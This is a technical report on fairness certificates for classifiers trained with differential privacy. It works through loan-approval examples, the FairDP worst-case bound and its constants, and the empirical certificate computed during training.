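# Certifying Group Fairness During Training: Worst-Case Bounds and Empirical Estimates

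## What gap does a fairness certificate bound?

A fairness certificate is an upper limit on how differently a classifier treats groups of people, backed by a proof or by a statistical argument with a stated chance of failure. A classifier is a program that sorts people into two classes, such as applicants who get a loan and applicants who don't, and training sets the program's numbers from past examples. Anyone with suitable data can check a finished classifier for unequal treatment, but the certificates in this report are produced during training. Each certificate limits a particular measure of the difference in treatment, called a gap, and the same model can look fair by one gap and very unfair by another.

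### Three gaps from one table

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loan applications from two groups of customers, A and B. Suppose also that the bank knows whether each of 400 applicants would repay, including those it rejected, although a real bank usually wouldn't know this about rejected applicants. Approval is the positive decision, and "would repay" is the positive true label.

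| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Would repay | 160 | 120 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 144 | 96 |
| Would default | 40 | 80 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 4 | 40 |
| All approvals | 148 | 136 |

A group's positive rate is the share of its members whom the model approves. Here it is 148/200 = 0.74 for A and 136/200 = 0.68 for B. The difference, 0.06, is the demographic parity gap.

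The equality-of-opportunity gap is the same difference in approval rates, but only among people who would repay. The model approves 144/160 = 0.90 of them in group A and 96/120 = 0.80 in group B, so the gap is 0.10. This criterion comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The paper's stricter criterion, equalized odds, also compares people who would default. The model approves 4/40 = 0.10 of them in group A and 40/80 = 0.50 in group B, a difference of 0.40.

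So the demographic parity gap is only 0.06 even though the bank treats defaulters in the two groups very differently. About 3% of the approved applicants in group A would default, against 29% in group B. Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity for this reason, since it lets a lender pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other as long as the percentages match. It also penalises a perfect model. If the bank approved everyone who would repay and nobody else, it would approve 80% of A and 60% of B, so the demographic parity gap would rise to 0.20 while the other two gaps fell to zero. Limiting the demographic parity gap therefore doesn't limit the other two, or vice versa.

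One formula covers all three. Tran, Fioretto and colleagues (2023), in *FairDP*, the training method that serves as the main worked case from the next section on, write it in this form:

gap(e) = max over groups u, v of ( Pr(positive | group u, event e) − Pr(positive | group v, event e) )

The event e determines which people the formula includes. For demographic parity, e is empty and the formula includes everyone. For equality of opportunity, e is "the true label is positive". For equalized odds, e is the true label, so one applies the formula twice, once to the people who would repay and once to the people who would default. The formula takes the maximum over ordered pairs of groups, A minus B as well as B minus A, so it needs no absolute value. With more than two groups, it gives the highest rate minus the lowest. Tran and colleagues suggest handling several protected attributes by crossing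 them. For example, two genders and five racial categories make ten groups, and the gap is the largest difference between any two of them.

### Equalized odds has no single number

Running the formula twice gives two differences, 0.10 and 0.40, and the usual ways of combining them give different results. Fairlearn, an open-source library for measuring fairness, returns the larger difference by default, here 0.40, and offers the mean, 0.25, as an option. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) weights each difference by how common its label is. In the table, 70% of applicants would repay, so the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19.

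Another toolkit, AIF360, also includes a signed average, in which differences in opposite directions offset each other. The model favours B by 0.40 among defaulters and disfavours B by 0.10 among repayers, so the average of B minus A is (0.40 − 0.10)/2 = 0.15. According to the AIF360 documentation, a value of 0 indicates equality of odds, but differences of +0.10 and −0.10 would also average to 0.

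A bank could thus truthfully state that a model's equalized-odds gap is below 0.20, using the class-weighted average, even though the model approves defaulters in one group five times as often as in the other. A certified limit on the larger difference also holds for both averages, but a limit on an average allows the larger difference to exceed it. With 30% defaulters, for example, a limit of 0.19 on the class-weighted average still allows a difference among defaulters of up to 0.19/0.3, or about 0.63.

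### How the model gets its numbers

Most classifiers compute a score for each person and compare it with a threshold. Hardt and colleagues use the FICO credit score as an example. People with higher scores are more likely to repay, and a lender approves everyone above some cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes the approval rates in the table. In a neural network, the earlier layers turn an application into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get the score. Tran and colleagues set the threshold at 0. With last-layer weights of (0.5, −0.8), an applicant with the embedding (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 and gets a loan. With weights of (0.4, −0.9), the same applicant scores −0.1 and is rejected. For people near the threshold, a small shift in the weights can change the decision.

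Training finds those weights by many small corrections. A loss function measures how badly the model's output misses the true label. At each step the algorithm picks a small random set of training examples, called a mini-batch, and computes the gradient of the average loss on them. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. The algorithm then multiplies each entry by a constant called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 whose gradient entry is 0.2 becomes 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48. This procedure doesn't take groups into account unless someone designs it to, and Tran and colleagues point out that a random batch can contain very unequal numbers from each group, which makes the groups' influence on the model unequal too.

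Clipping limits how far a single example can move the weights. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch and shrink any whose length exceeds a limit C. A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so with C = 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. A gradient shorter than 1 stays as it is. They clip before averaging because clipping only the average, as is usual in ordinary training, would not limit each example's share. The same operation works on any vector, and FairDP also applies it to the last layer's weights.

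Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a training result. To achieve it, Abadi and colleagues clip the gradients, sum them, and add random numbers from a bell curve to each entry of the sum. The standard deviation of this noise is σ × C, where σ is the noise scale and C is the clipping limit. With σ = 4 and C = 1, the noise on each entry has a typical size of 4, while one person can move the whole sum by at most 1, so an observer has trouble telling whether that person took part. Dividing by the batch size then shrinks the noise to about 0.007 per entry in a batch of 600 people and 0.2 in a batch of 20. The noise can reduce accuracy, and Papernot and Thakurta note in *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy* that the loss typically grows as the privacy gets stronger.

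The formal definition compares two datasets that differ in one person's record. For any set of possible training results, the probability of landing in that set with one dataset must be at most e^ε times the probability with the other, plus a small allowance δ. (Here e is the constant 2.718, not the event e above.) The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities may differ by a factor of about 1.1, and at ε = 2 by a factor of about 7.4. In one setting from Abadi and colleagues, 10,000 steps with σ = 4, batches of 1% of the data and δ = 0.00001 use a privacy budget of about 1.26. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters and a budget of at most 2, where the protected unit is a stretch of 1,024 tokens of text instead of a person. According to NIST, the US standards agency,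 small groups stand out more in data and may need more noise to protect them.

### Measurement, constraint, estimate, certificate

Suppose the bank's 400 applicants are held-out data, meaning they played no part in training. Then 0.06 is a measured gap, computed by counting, and it is exact for those 400 people.

A constraint or penalty instead changes how the model is trained. *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (2020) writes demographic parity as one equation per group, which sets the group's positive rate equal to that of the whole population. In the bank's case, the overall rate is 284/400 = 0.71, so the equations would pull A's rate down from 0.74 and B's up from 0.68. Equalized odds takes two equations per group, one for each true label. A penalty is less strict than a constraint. It adds a multiple of the gap to the loss, and training trades the gap off against accuracy.

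Either way, the algorithm works on the training data, and success there may not carry over to new data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained models with and without fairness penalties, trying three different penalties, and compared the gap on the training data with the gap on new data. The two gaps differed noticeably for every method, especially when training data were scarce. Some penalties reduced this difference slightly, while others increased it, in certain cases to twice that of ordinary training. A small gap during training is therefore weak evidence about the gap on new data, and training with a fairness penalty is not evidence that the gap is bounded.

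The bank presumably cares about the true gap, which covers everyone who might apply. Bastian and colleagues use separate notation for this and the empirical gap, which is calculated from a sample. As an estimate of the gap among future applicants, the measured 0.06 can be too low as easily as too high. The rates behind it can change a lot with a few decisions, since group A has only 40 defaulters and two more approvals would have raised their approval rate from 0.10 to 0.15. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that they knew the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes and groups, and most of the work on certificates is about doing without that assumption.

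A certificate adds a guaranteed upper bound on the gap. Tran and colleagues call a training method τ-fair if its gap is at most τ, a number between 0 and 1. If the true demographic parity gap is 0.07, then 0.08 and 0.90 are both correct certificates, but only 0.08 is useful. A certificate of 1 is vacuous because it is correct for every classifier. A valid certificate of 0.08 can also coexist with a measured gap of 0.10 because of sampling error in the test set. Certification does not require a fairness constraint during training. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) certifies models regardless of how they were trained, by querying them and allowing for sampling error.

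### Probability over what?

Statements about certificates contain several probabilities, and papers don't always stop to say what is random.

In the formula for the gap, Pr(positive | group u, e) is the probability that a fixed model gives a positive prediction to a person picked at random from the members of group u who satisfy e.

Segal and colleagues call a model ε-fair with confidence 1 − δ if its gap exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Here ε is a limit on the gap and δ is a chance of error, and neither is a privacy parameter. A finished model's true gap is fixed, so only the sample can vary. At δ = 0.05, if the procedure were repeated with fresh data, it would issue a limit below the true gap at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a particular model has a 95% chance of being fair. Bastian and colleagues also state their guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ over the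 draw of the sample.

Training is a third source of randomness. With noise in the gradients, two runs on identical data produce different weights, and an applicant near the threshold may get a loan from one run and a rejection from the other. Tran and colleagues define the probability of approving a given applicant over this noise, and average it over the group to get a noise-averaged positive rate. This rate is a property of the training procedure and may differ from the positive rate of the model the bank uses. For example, one of two equally likely runs might approve 90% of A and 50% of B, while the other approves 50% of A and 90% of B. The noise-averaged rate is 70% for both groups, so the gap between them is zero, but either model has a gap of 0.40.

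Bastian and colleagues face a similar problem. Part of their theory covers a classifier that picks a model at random for each decision, but a bank would normally want one fixed model. A classical result shows that a fixed classifier that takes a vote among the models has at most twice the error of the random one. But a gap is a difference between two rates, so bounding it requires lower as well as upper bounds on the rates, and the classical result gives only upper bounds. They therefore need a different argument for the fixed classifier.

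### Who wants one, and why one measurement may not do

Segal and colleagues describe a setting with three parties. A company owns a model and wants to keep it secret. A client submits personal data, receives a decision, and wants to know that the model is fair without seeing it. A regulator tests the model on the client's behalf. Each party has some reason to want more than a single measured gap.

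The regulator may have little data, and the company may already know those data. Segal and colleagues point out that the company could then build an unfair model that passes the test by behaving well on the test cases and differently on everyone else. The company could also pass the test with one model and use another. To prevent this swap, they propose that the regulator cryptographically sign a compressed fingerprint of the model it tested, and that the client accept a decision only from a model whose fingerprint matches the signature.

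A company acting in good faith has a less obvious form of the first problem. If its engineers measure the gap on the same test set after every training run and keep the model with the smallest one, the test set has become part of the training, and the gap they report will tend to be too low. They would also like to know the size of the gap during training, while they can still act on it.

*Fair representation learning* processes people's data once so that others can build their own classifiers on the result. Nobody can measure the gaps of those classifiers when the data is processed, because they do not exist yet. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) therefore limits the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on the processed data. The probability that training produces data that allows a larger gap is at most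 δ.

Bastian and colleagues distinguish guarantees calculated after training from guarantees that shape the training. Their algorithm minimises a combination of upper bounds on the error and the gap, so the finished model comes with both bounds. FairDP instead derives its bound from the noise that differential privacy has already added to the weights.

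## How does training noise give a worst-case bound?

FairDP uses the noise of differential privacy both to protect the people in the training data and to make every decision partly random. If decisions are random enough, any two people must have similar odds of getting a loan, so any two groups must have similar average odds. Tran and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2023 and published a revised version in 2025 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The two versions use different algorithms and formulas.

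### One round of training

FairDP keeps one general model. In every round, it makes a copy for each group, trains each copy on that group's data alone, and averages the copies. With K groups, a round of the 2025 version has four steps.

1. The algorithm clips the general model's last-layer weights at length M.
2. It makes K copies of the general model, one per group.
3. For each group, it draws a random batch from that group's data, clips each person's gradient at C, and adds the gradients up with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σC on every entry. Then it divides by the batch size and moves the group's copy by the learning rate η times the result.
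4. It averages the K copies, weight by weight, to get the new general model.

The last-layer weights in the loan example, (0.5, −0.8), have length 0.94. With M = 0.5, the first step shrinks them to about (0.27, −0.42). The score of the applicant with embedding (2, 1) falls from 0.2 to about 0.11, so the applicant still gets the loan. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor can't change the sign of anyone's score, provided the last layer has no separate constant term, so this clipping changes no decision by itself. It makes the weights smaller compared with the noise added two steps later.

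Separate copies keep the privacy accounting simple. Each person belongs to one group and so affects only one copy per round, and averaging the noisy copies reveals nothing new about anyone. The privacy budget for one group's training therefore covers the whole procedure. Separate copies also give each group equal weight in the average, regardless of size. A small group's copy is noisier, however, because the algorithm samples every group at the same rate, which gives small groups small batches.

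Tran and colleagues run most of the training with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each entry of the gradient using that entry's past values. They switch to the plain steps described above for the last tenth of training because the bound is derived for those steps.

### From noise to a chance of approval

The derivation looks only at the final round. It treats everything before that round as fixed, along with the clipped gradients in it, so that the only randomness left in the last layer is the noise from step 3. Suppose each group's batch has b people. The noise then shifts each weight in a group's copy by an amount with standard deviation ησC/b. Averaging K independent copies divides this by √K, so the noise on each weight of the general model has standard deviation

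σ0 = ησC / (b√K)

Let w be the last layer's weights as they would be without this noise, and let z be a person's embedding. The score adds up weights multiplied by embedding entries, and a sum of this kind over bell-curve numbers follows a bell curve itself. Its mean is the noise-free score w·z, and its standard deviation is σ0 times the length of z, written ‖z‖. The person gets a positive decision if the score lands above 0, which has probability

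Pr(positive | person) = 1/2 + 1/2 erf( w·z / (σ0 ‖z‖ √2) )

Here erf is the error function. For positive x, erf(x) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve lands within x√2 standard deviations of the mean. It is 0 at x = 0, about 0.52 at 0.5, 0.84 at 1 and 0.995 at 2. For negative values, erf(−x) = −erf(x).

If w = (0.5, −0.8) and σ0 = 1, the applicant with embedding (2, 1) has a noise-free score of 0.2. The noise added to this score has a standard deviation of 2.24, so the chance of approval is about 54%.

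Earlier rounds add noise too, but the derivation uses only the final round's noise, which has a simple distribution regardless of what came before. Noise from one round changes the gradients in the next, so the accumulated effect has no simple distribution. The derivation can ignore noise in the network's earlier layers for the same reason. That noise changes the embedding z, but the formula holds for every z, and the last layer's noise is drawn separately.

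### Removing the person from the formula

The formula still depends on the applicant. To get rid of the applicant, Tran and colleagues use a standard inequality: the product w·z is never larger than ‖w‖ × ‖z‖, and it reaches that value only when w and z point the same way. Substituting this into the formula cancels ‖z‖. Everyone's chance of approval therefore lies between

1/2 − 1/2 erf( ‖w‖ / (σ0√2) ) and 1/2 + 1/2 erf( ‖w‖ / (σ0√2) )

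In the example, ‖w‖ = 0.94 and σ0 = 1, so every applicant's chance is between 17% and 83%, whatever their application looks like.

The model's input doesn't include an applicant's group, and the proof assumes that, once the applicant's features are known, neither the group nor the true label affects the decision. A group's noise-averaged positive rate is then the average of its members' chances, so it lies in the same range. Two groups' rates can therefore differ by at most the width of that range, which is erf(‖w‖/(σ0√2)), or 0.65 in the example. The same bound holds among only the people who would repay and among only those who would default, so it covers both differences in equalized odds as well as the gap in overall positive rates.

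The remaining step replaces ‖w‖ with something known before training starts. The weights begin the round with length at most M, and the gradient step can add at most η times the length of the average gradient. In the 2025 version this gives

gap ≤ erf( (MK + ηC) / (Kσ0√2) ) + a term of order 1/√N

### A stray factor of K

Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by K turns the numerator into M + ηC/K, so the proof has limited the length of the average gradient to C/K. That limit is wrong. Each group's average gradient has length at most C, and the average of K such vectors also has length at most C. The corrected bound is

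gap ≤ erf( (M + ηC) / (σ0√2) )

The error probably comes from the 2023 version, which sums gradients instead of averaging them. In that version, the limit is C times the total number of people in all the batches, divided by K, and dividing by K is correct.

The difference matters little when M is large compared with ηC, but it matters a lot when the bound could be small. With two groups, M = 0, σ = 100 and ten people per group in each batch, the published formula gives 0.056 and the corrected one gives 0.112. The noise-averaged gap can reach 0.112 if everyone in group A would repay, everyone in group B would default, and the two groups' embeddings are long and point in opposite directions, because every clipped gradient then pushes the weights the same way. With ten groups, the published formula can be too low by a factor of almost ten.

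The extra term of order 1/√N covers the error from estimating the noise-averaged rates with N sampled models, which FairDP produces as an ensemble at the end of training. The theorem gives no constant for this term. In an appendix, Tran and colleagues put the error for a group of n people at about 1/(2n√N), but their own variance formula gives 1/(2√(nN)), which is also the figure in the 2023 version. Both figures assume that people's decisions are independent, although each sampled model applies the same noisy weights to everyone. If each model makes the same decision for a whole group, the typical error is 1/(2√N), regardless of the group's size. For N = 100 and n = 10,000, the three formulas give 0.000005, 0.0005 and 0.05.

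### The bound in numbers

In their experiments Tran and colleagues set M between 0.1 and 1.0 and used a learning rate of 0.005 for the last tenth of training. Take two groups, M = 0.5, η = 0.005, C = 1, σ = 1 and 256 people per group in each batch. Then

σ0 = (0.005 × 1 × 1) / (256 × √2) ≈ 0.000014

and the argument of erf is 0.505 / (0.000014 × √2), or about 26,000. Since erf(3) is already 0.99998, the bound is 1.

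Substituting the definition of σ0 into the corrected bound shows where the 26,000 comes from:

argument of erf = (b/σ) × √(K/2) × (1 + M/(ηC))

With two groups, the square root is 1. The first factor is 256 and the last is 101. Lowering M can remove only the last factor. Even with M = 0, when the weights would start the final round at zero, the argument would still be 256, and the bound would differ from 1 only after more than 28,000 decimal places.

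Counting the noise from earlier rounds wouldn't make the bound useful either. If the noise accumulated over 10,000 rounds, σ0 would grow by a factor of 100, and with M = 0.5 the argument would still be about 260.

For a bound of 0.1, the argument has to fall to about 0.089, which would require a σ of about 291,000 with the settings above. The noise on each weight would then have a standard deviation of about 4, while the whole vector of learned weights has length at most 0.505. Even with M = 0, σ would have to be about 2,900.

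Noise scales in use are far below this. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) lists values of 0.72 to 0.85 for batches of 256 with a privacy budget of 4. VaultGemma, the Google language model with a budget of 2, needed about 0.61, according to Sinha and McKenna. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) includes a noise scale of 66, for a very strict budget of 0.01. Even at 66, a bound of 0.1 for two groups requires M close to zero and no more than five people per group in a batch. At 0.85, the bound cannot fall below 0.90, even with M = 0 and one person per group.

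### A bound that cannot fail

The word "vacuous" for a bound like this one comes from generalization theory, which studies how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of guaranteeing that a network will misclassify fewer than 500% of new images.

Vacuous bounds, meaning bounds of 1 or more, were long the norm for neural networks. One classical type of bound falls below 1 only when there are about as many training examples as network parameters, and modern networks have far more parameters than examples. Dziugaite and Roy, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), obtained a bound below 1 by optimising it for the particular network they had trained, and they called the dependence on data essential. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for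 Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that many later bounds hold for a randomised or compressed version of the network, and not necessarily for the original.

FairDP has the same two issues. Its worst-case bound uses only the training settings, not the data, and a better proof would not make it smaller. The networks in the experiments replace negative numbers with zero in their hidden layers, so no embedding has a negative entry. Suppose everyone in group A has the embedding (1, 0) and everyone in group B has (0, 1). With weights of (0.35, −0.35), which have length 0.5, A's members score 0.35 and B's score −0.35. Noise of 0.000014 per weight will practically never change either sign, so the model accepts all of A and refuses all of B. These weights and embeddings are compatible with the settings above, so any correct bound based on the settings alone must be about 1. The theorem guards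 against this worst case, and a population in which A's members mostly repay and B's mostly default would push training towards it.

The other issue is that the bound describes the training procedure, averaged over its noise, and not the single model that is released. With the same two groups and the noise per weight raised to 4, enough for a bound of 0.1, the chance of approval is about 53.5% for A and 46.5% for B, so the noise-averaged gap is only 0.07. But the signs of the two weights are now almost independent coin flips, and they differ in about half of all training runs. In those runs the bank's model accepts all of one group and refuses all of the other, so its gap is 1 even though the bound on the training procedure is correct.

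### Which way each setting pushes

According to the formula, more noise or a smaller M lowers the limit. Smaller batches also lower it because the algorithm divides the noise by the batch size. A higher learning rate lowers it by making the noise larger relative to the weights already learned, though the learning rate doesn't affect the limit when M = 0. More groups raise the limit because averaging more copies cancels more of the noise.

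An engineer who enlarges the batch usually also changes σ to keep the privacy budget fixed. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) works out how much σ must change. When σ is above about 1 and training passes over the data many times, σ has to grow with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the noise on the average gradient. When σ is below 1 and there are few passes, σ hardly changes, and quadrupling the batch cuts the noise almost to a quarter. Engineers like larger batches because the model learns from a cleaner signal, but the reduced noise loosens the fairness bound in both cases.

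Tran and colleagues conclude that stronger privacy goes with a better fairness certificate. But a worst-case bound can be small only if the decisions are close to coin flips, which limits the model's accuracy. If the bound is 0.1, everyone's chance of approval lies between 45% and 55%, and so does everyone's chance of a correct decision. Averaged over the noise, the model's accuracy is then at most 55%, and in general at most 1/2 plus half the bound.

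Measured gaps can also shrink because a model refuses nearly everybody. The 2025 version tests different values of M on Adult, a census dataset where the model predicts high income, and on a dataset of credit card defaults. At M = 0.25, all three measured gaps were 0 on both datasets, and accuracy was 0.75 on Adult and 0.78 on the credit card data. Only about 24% of people in Adult and 22% in the credit card data have a positive label, so a model that refused everybody would be about as accurate, and these models probably did refuse nearly everybody. The worst-case theorem describes a different way to reach fairness, with approval rates near 50% for all groups. At the settings worked through above, its bound would still be 1 with M = 0.25.

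More noise doesn't reliably shrink the measured gap. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reviews earlier work in which private training widened disparities for underrepresented groups, and one study in which it sometimes narrowed them when combined with a method that protects the worst-off group. In the theorem, more noise lowers the upper limit on the gap, but the gap itself can move either way until that limit is small enough to force it down.

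Another kind of certificate bounds how much the noise can change a model's fairness. *Fairness Certificates for Differentially Private Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues) proves that a group's positive rate can't change much when the model's parameters change a little. With enough training examples, the noise moves the parameters only slightly, so the private model ends up about as fair as the same model trained without noise. If that model has a gap of 0.40, the private one will also have a gap near 0.40. This result is useful to a bank that already has a fair model and wants to add privacy. FairDP's theorem instead guarantees a small gap for any data, but only when noise dominates.

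### The 2023 version

In the first version of the algorithm, each group's copy moves by the learning rate times the noisy sum of the gradients, without dividing by the batch size. A group with four times as many people in its batch can therefore pull its copy up to four times as far. The theorem reads

gap ≤ erf( (MK + ηmC)√K / (KησC√2) )

where m is the number of people in all the groups' batches together. It has no Monte Carlo term (an appendix adds one), and its constants are right.

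With the earlier numbers and m = 512, the argument of erf is 356 instead of 26,000. The two theorems are compatible because, at the same learning rate, a step based on a sum and its noise are both 256 times as large as they are with an average, so the noise is larger relative to M. With M = 0, the argument is 256 in both versions. The bound is 1 in every case. For Abalone, the smallest of the four benchmark datasets in the 2023 version, Tran and colleagues reported a worst-case bound of about 0.98.

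They also built a dataset to look for conditions in which the theorem would give a useful number. It has 10,000 people in two groups, one with 80% positive labels and the other with 80% negative labels. Twelve features separate the labels clearly, with averages of 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. For the last tenth of training, they cut the total batch to four people and raised the learning rate to 1.0, 200 times the usual value.

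A model trained without noise had a demographic parity gap of 0.41 and an AUC of 0.91. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive above a random negative, so random guessing gives 0.5.) At a privacy budget of 0.1, the worst-case bound on the gap was 0.13, but the AUC was 0.46, so the model had learned nothing. At a budget of 0.5, the bound was 0.34, the measured gap was 0.06 and the AUC was 0.62. At a budget of 1, the bound was 0.46, the measured gap was 0.18 and the AUC was 0.74.

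The last two bounds are informative, and the models do better than guessing. But 0.46 is more than the 0.41 gap of the model without noise, and two and a half times the measured gap. The limit on accuracy also applies to AUC, because comparing two people's scores uses the same calculation, with the difference of their embeddings in place of z. A bound of 0.46 limits the AUC, averaged over the noise, to 0.73. The reported 0.74 is at that limit, since a single run can land a little above the average. With the bound at 0.46, better training couldn't have raised the AUC much, even though the features allow at least 0.91.

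## How is the empirical certificate computed during training?

The worst-case bound is about 1 at ordinary settings because it has to hold for every possible applicant. To get a tighter certificate, Tran and colleagues use the formula from the previous step of the derivation, which gives one person's chance of approval, and average it over the people in the training data.

### The calculation

A person with embedding z gets a positive decision with probability

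1/2 + 1/2 erf( w·z / (σ0 ‖z‖ √2) )

where, as before, w is the last layer's noise-free weights and σ0 is the noise on each weight. Call w·z/‖z‖ the person's normalised score. At training step t, the calculation has five steps.

1. Take the general model's clipped last-layer weights and subtract η times the groups' average clipped gradient, leaving out the noise. This gives w.
2. Pass every person in the training data through the earlier layers to get an embedding, and compute the normalised score.
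3. Turn each score into a chance of approval with the formula above.
4. Average the chances over the members of each group who count for the gap in question.
5. Subtract the lowest group average from the highest.

In the loan example, step 4 covers everyone in the group for demographic parity and only those who would repay for equality of opportunity. Equalized odds also requires the calculation for those who would default. The algorithm can compute all three gaps in one pass through the data because it can store one chance per person and average these chances over different subsets.

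The extra computation comes from that pass. The Adult dataset has 48,842 people, and a training step with 256 people from each of two groups uses 512. Computing a certificate at every step would send up to 95 times as many people through the network as training does, although each pass takes less computation because it needs no gradients. Computing one every 100 steps would roughly double the number of people sent through the network.

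For the certificate to be correct, the embeddings should come from the earlier layers after the step, since those are the layers of the model the bank would release. σ0 is correct only for plain gradient steps, so a certificate computed while Adam is still running is based on the wrong amount of noise.

In the 2023 version, the certificate is just the difference from step 5, which Tran and colleagues describe as a bound that engineers can calculate "on-the-fly". The 2025 version allows for sampling error by computing an upper and a lower limit around each group's average and subtracting the lowest lower limit from the highest upper limit. If the averages are 0.74 and 0.68 and each has a margin of 0.05, the 2023 certificate is 0.06 and the 2025 certificate is 0.79 − 0.63 = 0.16. The 2025 version also adds the Monte Carlo term of order 1/√N.

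### When the noise matters

An applicant's chance of approval depends only on the ratio of the normalised score to σ0. The chance is 50% at a ratio of 0, 84% at 1, 98% at 2 and 99.9% at 3. The applicant whose chance was 54% at σ0 = 1 has a normalised score of about 0.09. That chance rises to 81% at σ0 = 0.1, and approval is practically certain at σ0 = 0.01.

The settings used earlier for the worst-case bound, M = 0.5 and σ = 1, give a σ0 of about 0.000014. A person's chance then lies between 2.5% and 97.5% only if their normalised score is within 0.000027 of zero. With weights of length 0.5, normalised scores can range from −0.5 to 0.5. If people were spread evenly over that range, about one in 18,500 would be that close to zero. For everybody else the erf term is +1 or −1, so each person adds 1 or 0 to the sum, and the group's average is the share of its members with a positive score.

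An example with four applicants in each group shows when this changes. Suppose the normalised scores are 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and −0.20 in group A, and 0.10, −0.02, −0.10 and −0.30 in group B.

| Noise per weight (σ0) | Average chance in A | Average chance in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000014 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

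In the first row, the calculation simply compares three approvals out of four with one out of four. The noise starts to affect the result when σ0 is about as large as the scores nearest to zero, here 0.02. With the settings above, σ0 would reach 0.02 only if σ were about 1,450, whereas typical noise scales are around 1.

The 2023 algorithm is noisier because it doesn't divide by the batch size. At the same settings, its σ0 is about 0.0035. If the weights still have length 0.5 and the scores are evenly spread, about 1.4% of people have between a 2.5% and 97.5% chance of a positive prediction, and the group averages move by less than one percentage point. The noise was large only on the dataset that Tran and colleagues built, where σ0 was about 0.7 times σ.

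At ordinary settings, the empirical certificate without its margin is the current model's gap on its training data. A bank could compute this gap by counting approvals, even for a model trained without noise. The certificate can be much smaller than the worst-case bound because it uses the data, and differential privacy contributes almost nothing to it. Like any gap measured on training data, it may not carry over to new people.

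### The gap of the lottery and the gap of the model

When the noise does matter, the certificate has the same limitation as the worst-case bound. It describes the distribution of noise that the current step could have drawn, but the bank uses the model from one particular draw.

Bastian and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a coin flip picks one of two classifiers for each person. The first makes a positive prediction for everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and the second does the reverse. The mixture has a gap of 0 even though each classifier has a gap of 1.

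A simple identity shows how much of the gap the averaging can hide. Divide a group's members into those the released model approves and those it refuses, and let p_yes and p_no be the average chances of approval in the two sets. Then

noise-averaged rate = released rate × p_yes + (1 − released rate) × p_no

Bastian and colleagues use an identity of this form, which they credit to Leblanc and Germain, to turn a guarantee for the mixture into one for a fixed classifier. Suppose the released model approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap of 0.80. If the noise is small, p_yes might be 0.999 and p_no 0.001, and the noise-averaged gap is 0.798. If the noise is large, with p_yes = 0.55 and p_no = 0.45 in both groups, the noise-averaged approval rates are 0.54 and 0.46, and their gap is 0.08, a tenth of the released model's gap.

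*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) makes a randomised fair classifier deterministic by always choosing the most likely class. This can lower accuracy or mildly violate the fairness constraint, but the change is small for one of the paper's two methods because its randomised classifier is already nearly deterministic.

For individuals, the effect of large noise is easier to see. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, derived the same formula for a simpler method, which trains a logistic regression without noise and then adds noise to its weights. They use 4p(1 − p), where p is a person's chance of a positive prediction, to measure how much retrained models disagree about that person. This is 0 if every retrained model would make the same prediction and 1 if both predictions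 are equally likely.

They also used another method to train 5,000 private models on each of several datasets, varying only the random seed. One mammography dataset includes a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. At a privacy budget of 2.5, most of the models classified the tumour correctly, and the disagreement was about 55%. At a budget of 0.5, 58% of the models classified it as malignant and 42% as benign, so the disagreement was about 97%. Any single model would produce the same prediction for this patient every time.

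Kulynych and colleagues considered the argument that such randomness is fair because it treats similar people alike. They replied that the argument holds only if the randomness is added at each decision. Private training produces one fixed classifier, and they compared its noise-driven decisions to choosing a job candidate by alphabetical order. The same reply applies to a noise-averaged gap, because any difference between the groups that one training run produces remains until the bank retrains the model.

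The quantities used to compute the certificate can also bound the size of this problem. If a person's chance is p, the released decision is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average distance from p is 2p(1 − p). The average distance between a group's released rate and its noise-averaged rate is therefore at most the group's mean of 2p(1 − p), which is half the mean disagreement. With two groups, the sum of their bounds is a bound on the average distance between the released model's gap and the certified gap. In the example with four applicants per group, this bound is 0.00 in the first row, 0.13 in the second, 0.46 in the third and 0.98 in the last. So at σ0 = 1, a certificate of 0.05 provides almost no information about the model that the bank would use.

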